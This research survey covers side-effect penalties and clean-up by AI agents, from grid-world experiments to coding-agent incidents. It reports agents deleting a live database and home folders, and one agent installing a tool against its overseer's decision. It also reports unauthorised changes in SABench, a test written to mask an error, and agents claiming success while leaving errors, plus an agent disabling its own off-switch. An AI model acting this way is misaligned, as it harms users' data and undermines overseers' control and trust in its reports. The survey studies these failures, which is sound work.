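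Turner and colleagues used five similar worlds and gave the agent 30 random reward functions. Their full method, with stepwise inaction and rollouts, behaved as intended in all five. The version with inaction from the start failed only the vase test, where it put the vase back to be broken. The starting-state version interfered with a moving pallet and disabled its own off-switch. In the world with a crate near a corner, five random functions were enough to make the agent careful, which supports the idea that the same kinds of damage hinder most goals.

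An agent never does better in these worlds by putting something back. The vase on the belt is the only test that involves doing so, and there it counts as the failure. Stepwise inaction therefore scored best on tests that didn't include the cupboard case, its main weakness.

### SafeLife

Each of these worlds has a handful of objects and one trap. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Nearby green patterns don't affect its score, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them.

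The agents in these experiments lost a fixed amount of reward for every cell that differed from its starting value, and regained it if they reset the cell. Of the penalties tested, this one comes closest to rewarding an agent for tidying up. The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times. Nothing in these levels moved until the agent disturbed it. Damage is shown as a share of the maximum possible.

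| Task | Weight of the penalty | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| Building patterns | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| Building patterns | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Removing red cells | 0 | 76% | 27% |
| Removing red cells | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| Removing red cells | 2 | 53% | 10% |

A penalty weight of 1 cut the damage by about 40% in the building task and 30% in the other, with a modest loss of performance. At higher weights, much of the improvement came from agents doing less. Damage was measured only at the end of each run, so the figures don't show whether agents repaired patterns or avoided them.

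Agents interfered on a large scale in levels that changed by themselves. Some of these levels contained a device that kept creating yellow cells at random. When agents had to remove red cells in them, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the damage to yellow patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agents destroyed new cells to bring the grid closer to its starting state. In a third kind of level, the agent only had to find the exit. Even a weight of 0.1 reduced the share of runs that reached it from 64% to under 7%, and it did not reduce the damage to green patterns.

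In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. The game has billions of states, so they couldn't use random functions of the whole grid as extra rewards. Instead, the agent first wandered at random, and a small neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. They used that number as the only extra reward function. The table compares the resulting agents with ones trained the same way without a penalty.

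| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Building patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Building patterns, with random yellow cells | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary number helped. In the levels with random yellow cells, attainable utility preservation had a clear advantage, because a penalty for differences from the starting state usually left the agent with no reward. In two of the three kinds of level without those cells, however, this simpler penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation did, though its agents earned less reward. All the agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, which is easier than being tested on new ones.

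The success of attainable utility preservation in SafeLife shows that it can reduce lasting damage in a complicated world. Because the game's green patterns are hard to rebuild once disturbed, this success is very little evidence of whether an agent would undo easily reversed changes, such as closing a door it had opened.

### What counts as a state?

Relative reachability compares every state with every other. The 16 kitchens from the tea example give 256 pairs, but a kitchen described by 30 facts has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a sample of representative states, but someone or something has to choose them. Attainable utility preservation needs to learn only a few values, which is why it could run on SafeLife.

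The choice of facts can also change what the robot should do. The earlier calculation included only the state of the cupboard. We can add the tea leaves, which are either dry or brewed. Brewing takes one step and is irreversible. Measured against the starting state, the finished tea then scores 0.475 whether the cupboard is open or closed.

This happens because the robot can't return to any state with dry leaves, whether or not it closes the cupboard. Both states with brewed tea are at least as easy to reach as they were at the start, so leaving the cupboard open adds nothing to the penalty. A designer could avoid this by scoring each fact separately and adding up the results, but that requires a list of facts, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

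"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would not count as a loss compared with that baseline. Similarly, if a robot lit the stove and then did nothing, the kettle would boil dry. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, but it is specific to driving.

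Even a complete description of the changes an agent makes doesn't identify which ones people mind. Milk and a teapot on the counter might be equally easy to reverse, but only the milk is a leftover. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner says that some side effects depend on what people value and others are too far away to affect the agent's own options. An agent could break a vase on the other side of the planet without losing any ability it would ever use. Turner thinks dealing fully with side effects will require more information about what things mean to people. Krakovna wants to keep such information to a minimum, but agrees that agents are unlikely to manage without it.

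### How heavy should the penalty be?

The tea robot's behaviour depends heavily on the penalty's weight. Suppose, as before, that each step of delay reduces its reward by 5%. The designer scores each fact separately against the starting state and applies the total as a penalty once, when the robot serves the tea. Brewing is irreversible, so the tea itself scores 0.5. Walking round a vase in the robot's way takes one extra step, as does closing the cupboard.

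| Weight | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1 | Breaks the vase and leaves the cupboard open |
| About 0.1 to 0.67 | Walks round the vase and leaves the cupboard open |
| 0.67 to 2 | Walks round the vase and closes the cupboard |
| Above 2 | Makes no tea |

Getting the robot to close the cupboard takes about seven times the penalty weight needed to protect the vase, although both take one step. A designer who stopped raising the weight once the vase was safe would still have a robot that leaves the cupboard open. With the stepwise baseline, no weight would get the robot to close the cupboard, because raising the weight also raises the penalty for closing it.

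Agents in the experiments also stopped doing their tasks when the penalty was too heavy. In Turner and colleagues' small worlds, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 never ended an episode by reaching its goal. Ending the episode would have removed all its ability to earn from the extra reward functions, and the penalty for that loss exceeded the reward for reaching the goal. In SafeLife, a weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights eventually made it stand still.

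Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. For the tea robot, this would mean stopping just below 2, where the robot still closes the cupboard. The method is safer than starting at zero and waiting for accidents, but someone has to test each setting. During training in SafeLife, they had to raise the weight gradually instead, because an agent that faces the full penalty too early learns to do nothing.

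Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best behaviour in each world. They could choose it because they had a score, hidden from the agent, for the behaviour they wanted. A designer who had such a score for a real kitchen would have little need for the penalty. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, raise the weight after each harmful action and lower it otherwise, but this also depends on someone recognising the harm.

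Another approach replaces the weight with a limit on how much task performance may drop. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which the agent puts its assigned task first, then reduces side effects as far as that limit allows. People may find such a limit easier to choose than a weight. A user can probably say whether it is acceptable for tea to take 30% longer, the time the three tidying steps would add, but would have no idea whether β should be 0.5 or 5.

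### Penalties for language-model agents

Little work from 2025 or 2026 develops these penalties further, and very little applies them to language-model agents. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, partly because it ensures that the agent is never penalised for doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites papers from 2017 to 2020 in its summary of research on side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied language-model agents' risky actions in evaluation rather than in training.

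Such a penalty should be easier to try in software than in a kitchen, because a program can save the starting state and compare it with the final one. Abrich suggests doing this for whole tasks and subtracting a penalty for unrequested changes. That study tested a narrower fix, which was to count the new records. It rejected all six runs with a duplicate payment request or song and accepted all six correct ones, but it still passed the agent that had started playing music. Comparing the whole final state could catch the music too, but it would have to ignore legitimate changes, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with several acceptable outcomes.

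*StateForge* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward of this kind. Each task comes with a list of the changes that should result. The agent earns credit for each correct change and loses credit for any other change that remains at the end. Full credit requires an exact match with the list. This credit makes up 90% of the total reward, and the rest depends on the format of the agent's output.

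For tidying, this has a clear advantage over stepwise inaction. It penalizes an agent that leaves a temporary record behind, but not one that deletes the record before finishing. The agent also has no reason to undo the changes it was asked to make, because they earn credit. In the kitchen, it would be rewarded for closing the cupboard and leaving the tea in place.

This depends on the list of correct changes, and someone has to supply one for every training task. As with the rewards for smaller patches, the agent still gets no penalty for a leftover that the comparison doesn't cover, such as a running server.

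## Can an agent work out what state people want left behind?

At home, nobody supplies a list of correct changes like the ones *StateForge* needs. A robot making tea would have to work out that the milk belongs in the fridge and that the teapot can stay on the counter. It could look for clues in how people have left the kitchen, consider what they will want to do there next, or learn their habits from examples and by asking questions.

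### Reading preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. If Alice crosses a room every day with a vase in her way, and the vase is still whole, she has probably been walking round it. A robot that arrives today can infer that she wants the vase intact without having seen her avoid it or been told.

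Their method turns this into a calculation:

1. The robot has a list of features that Alice might care about, such as the number of broken vases. It gives each one a weight, and θ stands for the whole set of weights.
2. For any θ, the robot predicts how Alice would behave. It assumes that she nearly always picks the better action when the difference is large and acts almost at random when it is small.
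3. It adds up the probability of every sequence of events that would have left the room as it is now.
4. It adjusts θ to make that total as large as possible.
5. It adds the resulting weights to those for the task Alice has set, and acts on the sum.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 look for the θ that maximises

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where s₀ is the room as the robot finds it and the sum covers every past τ that ends in s₀.

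A simplified example with cupboards shows how this could work. Suppose people who dislike open cupboards close them 90% of the time after use, and people who don't mind close them 30% of the time. A robot that initially considers both kinds of owner equally likely finds one closed cupboard. The odds that the owner dislikes open cupboards are then 3 to 1. If it finds three closed cupboards, all in regular use, the odds are 27 to 1, or about 96%. But a cupboard that nobody ever opens will be closed whatever the owner thinks, so it provides no evidence. The robot therefore has to know something about how people use the kitchen, as well as what it looks like.

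Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated rooms against an agent that follows only the task reward and against two side-effect penalties. One penalizes any change in the listed features, and the other is relative reachability.

| What the agent should do | Task reward alone | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
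| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, because the basket already has some | No | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, which Alice's instruction omits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Walk round a vase that was never in Alice's way | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The apples and the battery matter most for tidying because they require the agent to do something nobody asked for, whereas the penalties could only discourage it from making changes. The failure in the last row resembles the case of the unused cupboard, because Alice would have left that vase whole whether or not she cared about it. When the researchers stopped telling the agent where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and then walked round the vase.

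The demonstrations used five tiny worlds. The researchers supplied the list of features and the rules of each world, and tuned the balance between the inferred weights and the task for every method. Some inferences were also odd. In the battery world, Alice had used one of her two batteries, and the agent inferred partly that she disliked having batteries around.

The cup poses the same problem here as it did with the starting-state baseline. The state of the room is evidence that the cup belongs in the cupboard, and the instruction to make tea has to outweigh that evidence. As future work, Shah and colleagues suggest separating the lasting conditions of a room from the task its owner was doing, or having the robot ask when the two conflict.

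### When the room is already a mess

Two years later, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated robots with too many possible states to enumerate. Neural networks learned to simulate events backwards from the state the agent observed. From one snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, the agent learned to balance fairly well, though it sometimes fell over. When the task was running backwards, a much simpler method that just tried to keep the state similar to the snapshot scored about twice as high. In the household-style rooms, the researchers turned off the part that learns features and supplied the features by hand. The extended method was better at copying movements, but the results gave little evidence that it could learn what people want in a real kitchen.

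Lindner and colleagues also point out that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, so an agent could mistake neglect for preference. In the apple experiment, if the agent assumed that Alice had been at work for 100 steps and had picked only two apples, it concluded that she didn't much care about apples. By the same reasoning, a robot that finds a week's dirty dishes in the sink would conclude that the owner likes them there.

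Coding agents could make this worse for themselves. Forty old scratch files in a project folder suggest that the user doesn't mind scratch files, but an earlier agent may have left them. A new agent would then mistake them for evidence of the user's preferences and add more.

The state of a shared room is also a compromise between the people who use it. Lindner and colleagues note that their model treats the room as one person's work, so it can't tell that one flatmate keeps opening the window and another keeps closing it.

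Later work on tidying robots still uses the room as evidence, but with language models instead of simulated pasts. *RoboTidy* (2025) describes a robot that looks at what is already in each container, uses a language model to turn this into sorting rules, and applies the rules to new objects. The method needs no input from the user, but it depends on people having put things in the right containers. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, tested that assumption by misplacing objects in some scenes, and found that existing models performed poorly. Their system also uses past arrangements of the same room, which helps when the current arrangement is wrong, and it can leave an object where it is.

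### Leaving the kitchen ready for the next task

The robot could instead ask what people will want to do in the kitchen afterwards. A broken vase matters because nobody can put flowers in it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a reward for states from which the agent could carry out other tasks:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

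Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Vᵢ(s) is the reachability of that task's goal from state s, which is γᴺ as before. The weight β sets how much later tasks count relative to the current one. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the next task might begin at any moment.

For the cupboard, suppose the next task is either to have it closed, with probability p, or to have it open, with probability 1 − p. The robot has the tea in hand and earns 1 for serving it. Closing the cupboard first takes one step. Working through the formula, closing it pays only if

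β · (2p − 1) > 1

If the two tasks are equally likely, the left side is 0 and the robot leaves the cupboard open, however much weight it gives to the future. If p is 0.9, it closes the cupboard when β is above 1.25. If the household drinks a lot of tea and p is below a half, leaving the door open is the right choice by the robot's own measure.

Krakovna and colleagues mostly used equal probabilities for all possible goals, but they also added a baseline, so that the agent gets no credit for making a later task easier than it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The cupboard was closed to begin with, so the robot no longer gains by leaving it open for the next cup. Closing it is worthwhile whenever β · p > 1, which with equal probabilities means β must be above 2. In worlds without chance events, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability measured against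 inaction from the start, so it shares that penalty's weakness when irreversible changes such as brewing tea are involved.

The formula also leaves out the delayed harm to the milk, because it assumes the next task starts the moment the current one ends. It therefore scores leaving the milk out as no worse than leaving the cupboard open. If the next task is tomorrow's breakfast, the milk will have gone off. With γ at 0.9, the loss for a task that needs fresh milk in the fridge then rises from 0.1 to 1. A designer has to tell the robot when people are likely to come back, as well as what they will want.

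The added reward prevented damage in the experiments. In the hardest world, an agent collecting coins pushed three boxes into spots from which nobody could retrieve them. With a neural network estimating the future-task reward, the average number of boxes fell to about one. In the sushi world, where someone else was present, an agent without the baseline took the customer's food an average of 0.64 times per episode, because eaten sushi is no use for later tasks. With the baseline, this fell to 0.05. None of these worlds tests whether the agent puts something back after using it.

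### Returning the key

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, did test that. Instead of protecting the agent's own options, they reward it for what it leaves to others. Their agent receives its ordinary reward, multiplied by α₁, until it finishes. At the end it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind, V(s′) is how well someone else could do from there, and P(V) is the probability that V describes that person's interests. The coefficient α₂ sets how much the agent cares.

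In the main example, two agents each need to build a box in a factory, and there is only one key. The table shows each agent's rewards when both work at the same time. An agent loses 1 point per step, and loses 100 if it can't build its box.

| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
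| About 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second agent's score a weight of just over 1/90. This is a true restoration step, and the agent takes it without any rule about keys. Returning a shopping trolley is the same problem, and a small concern for the next person solves it when the step takes little effort and skipping it would do a lot of harm.

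The same reward can also lead the robot to put the milk away, because V(s′) can average over the situations in which the next person might arrive, including the next morning. If spoiled milk creates 60 steps of work for someone and putting it away takes the robot one step, any weight on V(s′) above 1/60 is enough, ignoring discounting. Whether the robot closes the cupboard depends on whether the next person is more likely to hit their head on the open door or to reach into the cupboard to make more tea.

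More concern for others isn't always better. In another example, an agent can cross a neighbour's garden, which upsets the neighbour. The agent walks round if it gives the neighbour's interests moderate weight, but if that weight is ten times as large, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

Caring about everyone also doesn't settle where an agent should leave things. Suppose several agents want to play with the same doll. If the first agent maximises the others' average reward, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it looks after whoever is worst off, it leaves the doll nearer the most distant agent. If it avoids making anyone worse off than before, it returns the doll to where it found it.

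Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic value functions or how to compare rewards between people. They return to people with differing values in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024). The later planner for restaurant robots used a similar idea, but a home robot would have to learn the probabilities of future tasks from the people who live there.

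### Learning where the shirts go

General knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing a particular household's preferences. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. The user gives it a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer and black shirts in the closet. A language model summarises these as a rule, here that light clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet, and applies it to new objects.

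They tested this on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. The table shows how often the model chose the right place for objects that weren't among the examples.

| What the model had to go on | Correct |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The user's examples | 78.5% |
| The examples, summarised as a rule by the model | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

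Random guessing would score around 30%, so common sense helped only a little. The model, a version of GPT-3, made sensible choices that didn't match this user's. A current model would probably write better rules, but it still couldn't deduce from general knowledge which drawer a particular person uses for shirts. In a real room, the robot put away 85% of 240 objects. It always chose the right place for objects it had located. The failures came from not seeing an object, misidentifying it or fumbling it.

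Real habits are less regular than those in the scenarios. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in a simulated pantry, fridge or similar space. In the fridge data, people differed from one another more than invented users who followed fixed rules did, and each person was also less consistent. Someone might group all the mugs together but not care which shelf they are on. The best models used both a person's past arrangements and the current state of the shelves. Collin and Ayub's tests used synthetic users whose profiles show how much tastes could differ. The "cluttercore" profile puts nearly everything on display, while the "exclusionist" profile leaves 72% of the objects out of the room's arrangement.

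An agent clearing up its own mess has an easier job than TidyBot, because it can record where each thing was before moving it. Milk taken from the fridge should nearly always go back there. Learned preferences matter more for things the task has created, such as a clean bowl or a useful test script, because these have no earlier place to return to.

### When to ask

An agent that is still unsure can ask, but it shouldn't ask about everything. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the trouble of asking. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that nobody wants the tea left in the pot, and making more would take five minutes. Pouring it away would waste a minute and a half on average, so a ten-second question is worthwhile. If it is 99% sure that the cupboard should be closed, and a mistake would waste two seconds of someone's time, it should just close the door.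 A question is more useful when the robot can reuse the answer. For example, if it asks where the bowls go, it can use the answer every time it washes one.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to agents that use websites for the same person over a long period. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking questions from the agent's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many. Its task score rose by 0.07, but a score that penalizes questions fell by 0.257.

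Current agents usually err in the other direction, by asking too few questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users with different personalities gave agents computer tasks and left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question 23.0% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%. No other model asked more than 5% of the time. Asking didn't reliably help, either. When an agent asked about a missing requirement on these tasks, it met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% when nothing was removed from the user's original request. *CLEAT* (2026) gives an example of how asking can fail to help. A user answered a question about airlines by asking for "the same airline logo on every plane", and an untrained agent pasted the phrase into a search.

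Agents may also fail to ask because the next action seems obvious. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a job and told agents that they could ask for clarification. In a simulated household, GPT-5.6 Sol carried on acting in 81.3% of its responses. The rate was 99.7% when its recent actions pointed to a next step, as when it had picked up an object and walked to a shelf, and 28.9% when it still had a choice to make. In some responses, the agent noted that the task was missing and carried on anyway. This suggests that an agent would be least likely to ask about the cupboard when it is holding a full cup in front of the table.

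Telling agents to ask more questions can also lead them to ask unhelpful ones. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent could find in a phone user's history from those that only the user knows. Adding a clarification step raised the success rate, but it also raised the share of questions that were unnecessary. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes GPT-5.2 asking someone 20 questions to help them choose a dress, including repeated questions and ones the user couldn't answer.

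An agent can find out some of what people want by looking instead of asking. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model estimate how far a request falls short of what the user needs, then allow it up to five lookups depending on the size of the gap. For example, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether she is free, and the agent can check. The method improved the coverage of unstated needs by only 0.07, and the estimated gap did not predict well how much the lookups helped. A tidying robot could similarly open the fridge to see whether there is a space where the milk was.

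People can't state some of their preferences until they see the result. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes users who can't state a preference when asked directly and realise they have it only when the agent shows them something relevant. Few people could list in advance everything they want done to a kitchen after tea, but most could look at a photograph of it and notice that the milk had been left out.

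## When does cleaning up do more harm than the mess?

A robot that clears the counter after making tea may throw out a jug of stock that someone was saving. Tidying too much can destroy something irreplaceable, while the mess left by agents that tidy too little, like most of those in InfraBench, is usually a nuisance.

### A database deleted along with the duplicates

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data and machine learning. In early 2026 he lost the live database behind those courses while Claude Code was clearing up duplicates that it had created itself. Fortune (2026) reported the incident in March, and Grigorev gave his own account in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

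He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a *state file* listing the resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. The accident happened in five steps.

1. Grigorev was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old one. With an empty list, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources from scratch, and Claude started doing so before he could stop it.
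2. He asked Claude to delete only the new resources, told it not to touch the live system and asked to see the list first. Claude began removing them one by one.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the real state file across in a zip archive. Claude unpacked it into the folder it was working in, so Terraform's list now described the live system.
4. Claude suggested running "terraform destroy" instead of deleting things individually. Grigorev hadn't noticed that the list had changed, and he agreed.
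5. The command deleted the live database. Amazon's cloud service deleted the nightly backups with it, which Grigorev hadn't known it would do.

Amazon had kept a hidden copy, and took 24 hours to make it available to Grigorev. He doesn't blame Claude, since he saw the command and approved it. He also thinks he wouldn't have made the mistake by hand, because he would have known what he was unpacking and where.

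The instruction in step 2 was good, and Claude seems to have followed it while it worked through a list of duplicates. The trouble started when the deletion began to depend on a different list, which no longer recorded what Claude had made.

### Right folder, wrong name

In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explaining why GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted some users' files in the coding tool Codex. On many computers, $HOME refers to the folder that holds a user's personal files. The model tried to redefine $HOME to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Sottiaux said there had been a handful of reports, mostly from people who had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since made Codex check the target of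 a deletion command before running it.

Docker describes a similar accident from November 2025. Claude Code had accidentally created a folder called "~" and later tried to remove it. On the command line, an unquoted ~ means the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. Both agents were trying to remove something of their own, but the name they used for it referred to something else.

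A model can also assume too readily that it has permission. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding partly to the model treating actions as allowed unless explicitly prohibited. On a test of whether models avoid overwriting users' data, the largest GPT-5.6 model scored 0.83, slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. OpenAI reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 to take destructive actions.

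### How often do agents do more than they should?

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the request permits, and a program compares this list with what the agent did. An agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage, for example, shouldn't also comment on a linked internal ticket. Eleven models attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the 2,211 runs included an unauthorised change.

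Unauthorised changes also appeared in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, but that figure is somewhat misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The right response was to ask which one, so these tasks had no goal to check and every run counted as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. On the ambiguous ones, agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time, despite instructions to ask.

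In SABench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, while their rates of achieving the goal were much closer (85.6% and 90.5%). The rate of unauthorised changes was 9.4% when the target stood alone and 22.1% when it belonged to something larger, such as a recurring meeting or an e-mail thread. None of these tasks is a clean-up job, so SABench can't show how often agents tidy too much. But many leftovers also sit among related things that belong to someone else, which is where agents in this test went wrong most often.

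Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested clean-up directly in *RepoClean*. They restored old code that developers had deleted from 34 open-source software projects, choosing cases where this broke passing tests. Agents had to find and remove the obsolete code without damaging the current version. The average task involved 257 lines across about 16 files. The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, got every test passing again in 23% of the 200 tasks, even though it deleted an average of 76% of the obsolete lines.

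All seven models also broke things that had been working. On the 113 tasks where some tests still passed at the start, agents caused at least one of those tests to fail in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15%. In 72 of those 115 runs, they also repaired something else. In one task, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current program needed, then wrote a test to check that the method was gone. The test passed, but it couldn't catch the error because it was based on the same mistaken belief as the deletion.

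Removing obsolete code in RepoClean was harder than clearing up one's own mess because the agents hadn't written the code. Yuan and colleagues had also removed each project's history and made all the file dates identical, so the agents had to judge from the code alone what was still needed.

The same study shows agents tidying too little. When the instructions mentioned repairing the program but not clean-up, the share of obsolete lines that three of the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. The share of tests they repaired changed much less, so a user who looked only at the tests would hardly have noticed the difference.

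### Clean-up that stops too early

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university laboratory that used six AI agents for its daily work. An oversight agent passed on the lead researcher's decision not to install a software tool. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the tool to the main agent for discussion. When the researcher said "continué", meaning "keep talking", the main agent took it as approval and started installing the tool.

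About 18 hours later, the oversight agent found an unauthorised package during a routine review, removed it and issued a correction to the main agent. A forensic review days afterwards found 107 unauthorised folders on the disk. It also found that the installation had overwritten the registry that listed the agents' skills, so all 17 original skills had disappeared from it.

The oversight agent had removed the part of the mess that it could see. Finding the rest took a systematic comparison of the files and the registry with what should have been there. Even deleting all 107 folders wouldn't have restored the 17 missing registry entries, because removing additions can't restore anything the agent has overwritten.

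Agents also submit incomplete clean-up as finished work. GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve 154 of the RepoClean tasks, and in every case it submitted its changes before time ran out.

### Can the change be undone at all?

An agent that undoes a change doesn't have to decide what counts as mess, because it only aims to return to an earlier state. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five *reversibility classes* by how fully they can be undone.

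| Class | What recovery involves | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can return | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that leaves a small internal table behind when deleted | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
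| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending confidential information to an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three requirements:

- A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
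- Whoever is acting can put that state back without help from anyone else.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Grigorev's accident shows why the second requirement matters. He thought his nightly backups would let him restore the database himself. A copy existed, but only Amazon could reach it, so the deletion belonged in R3. He now exports a separate copy every night to storage that doesn't depend on the database or on Terraform.

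The class can also depend on details an agent is unlikely to know. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor came back in none of the three. An agent that closes a few stray tabs at the end of a job could therefore delete someone's half-written message.

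The labels are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's collection gives draft labels to 536 tools. One of them checked a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the draft. Another 67 put the tool in a higher class. The scheme also suits software better than household robots, because it puts changes to the physical world in R3, which presumably means that a robot should ask before doing something as minor as opening a cupboard.

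### Going back to an earlier state

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, built a system that lets an agent or its user return to an earlier point in the work. It offers three operations:

- **Snapshot** saves the files and running programs in the agent's sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer.
- **Rollback** returns to a saved snapshot.
- **Fork** starts a separate copy of the work from a snapshot, so the agent can try something without affecting the original.

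Online services are harder to roll back because many can't save or restore snapshots. For these, the system records a *compensating action*, such as writing the old value back into a database row, whenever the agent changes something. Rollback then restores the local files and carries out the recorded actions.

Undoing only some of an agent's changes can leave a new mess. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that cleans up records in an online database and writes a report on its computer about the changes. If a rollback removes the report but not the changes, the database is still altered and the explanation is gone. The model also has to be informed of the rollback, because its history still describes changes that no longer exist. In tests on system and database administration, managing all this added only 1 to 3% to task time.

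Rollback is less useful for tidying up after a task that succeeded. A snapshot from before the robot made the tea has a clean kitchen but no tea, and one from afterwards has the tea, the open cupboard and the lit stove. The user wants the tea and everything else in order, but no snapshot contains that because the kitchen has never been in that state. Restoring the earlier snapshot would remove the tea, which is the unwanted kind of offsetting that some side-effect penalties encourage.

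A coding agent can avoid having to list what to remove by working in a separate copy of the project. It could transfer only the finished patch to the real project and discard the rest, including any test scripts and servers. But it then has to list what to keep, and if it forgets something, the user loses a file they wanted, which may be worse than being left with an unwanted one. Discarding the copy also doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it.

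When a task fails, the user often wants everything put back as it was. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents given 28 office and healthcare tasks either finished correctly or left no unintended lasting change. With instructions written by experts, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 78.6% of the tasks correctly and failed harmlessly on 10.7%. On the other 10.7%, it reported success but left something wrong. In one run, an agent added a new patient to a dental practice's records with the wrong insurance number and reported success. A system that rolled back only when the agent reported failure would have kept that record.

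### What a rollback can erase

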